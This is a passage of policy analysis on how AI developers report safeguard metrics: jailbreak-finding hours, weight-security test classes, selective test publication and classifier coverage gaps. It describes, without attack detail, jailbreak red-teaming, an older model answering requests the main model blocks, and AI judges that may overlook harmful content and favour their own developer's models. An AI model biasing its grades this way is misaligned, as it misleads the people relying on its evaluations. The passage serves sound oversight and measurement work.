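The number of expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak is the most obvious common measure, since several testers already report something like it. But the figure depends on how many teams a company hires and how it counts their hours. Suppose a team needs 100 hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. If ten such teams work at once, the first success will come after ten hours on average. If companies report the time until the first success, one that hired a single team would report 100 hours and one that hired ten would report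 ten, even though their safeguards are identical. Adding up all the teams' hours gives an average of 100 in both cases.

Reports of testers' hours should also include the test date, because testers with better AI tools work faster. The tests have to cover the whole system. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead, so testers should grade that answer too. A high figure for Fable would not apply to Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards.

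Companies increasingly use AI models to judge whether an answer counts as successful. Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that these judges may overlook harmful information and may prefer models made by their own developer. Either problem could determine the ranking in a comparison between companies. Human experts should check a sample of every company's grades without knowing which model gave which answer.

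For weight security, a suitable rating would be the class of attacker a company has withstood in testing. A company might report that it withstood a test attack by an OC3 team, meaning one with the resources of a criminal syndicate. But RAND's OC3 class covers budgets from $10,000 to $1 million, so a company that spent $20,000 on a test and one that spent $1 million could both claim OC3. Companies should publish the budget as well as the class.

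Companies could also choose which test results to publish. Suppose a defence stops only half the attacks of a certain class. If the company pays for five independent tests, there is a 97% chance that it passes at least one, and it could truthfully publish only a passing result. Announcing each test to an outside body before it starts, as medical researchers register trials, would prevent this.

The share of traffic covered by classifiers is the easiest of the three measures to calculate and the easiest to misread. Anthropic's contractor gap involved about 133 million exchanges over eleven months. If a company that size handled a hypothetical billion exchanges a day, it could have reported 99.96% coverage throughout the gap. The percentage also depends on whether a company counts requests, users or words. If it counts requests, AI agents that send thousands of routine ones would raise the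 percentage without protecting anyone.

Full coverage doesn't show that the classifiers block the right things. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, and a coverage figure would not reflect that change. Companies could publish the coverage figure for their least-covered route and the length of their longest gap. In the contractor case, those would have been 0% and eleven months.
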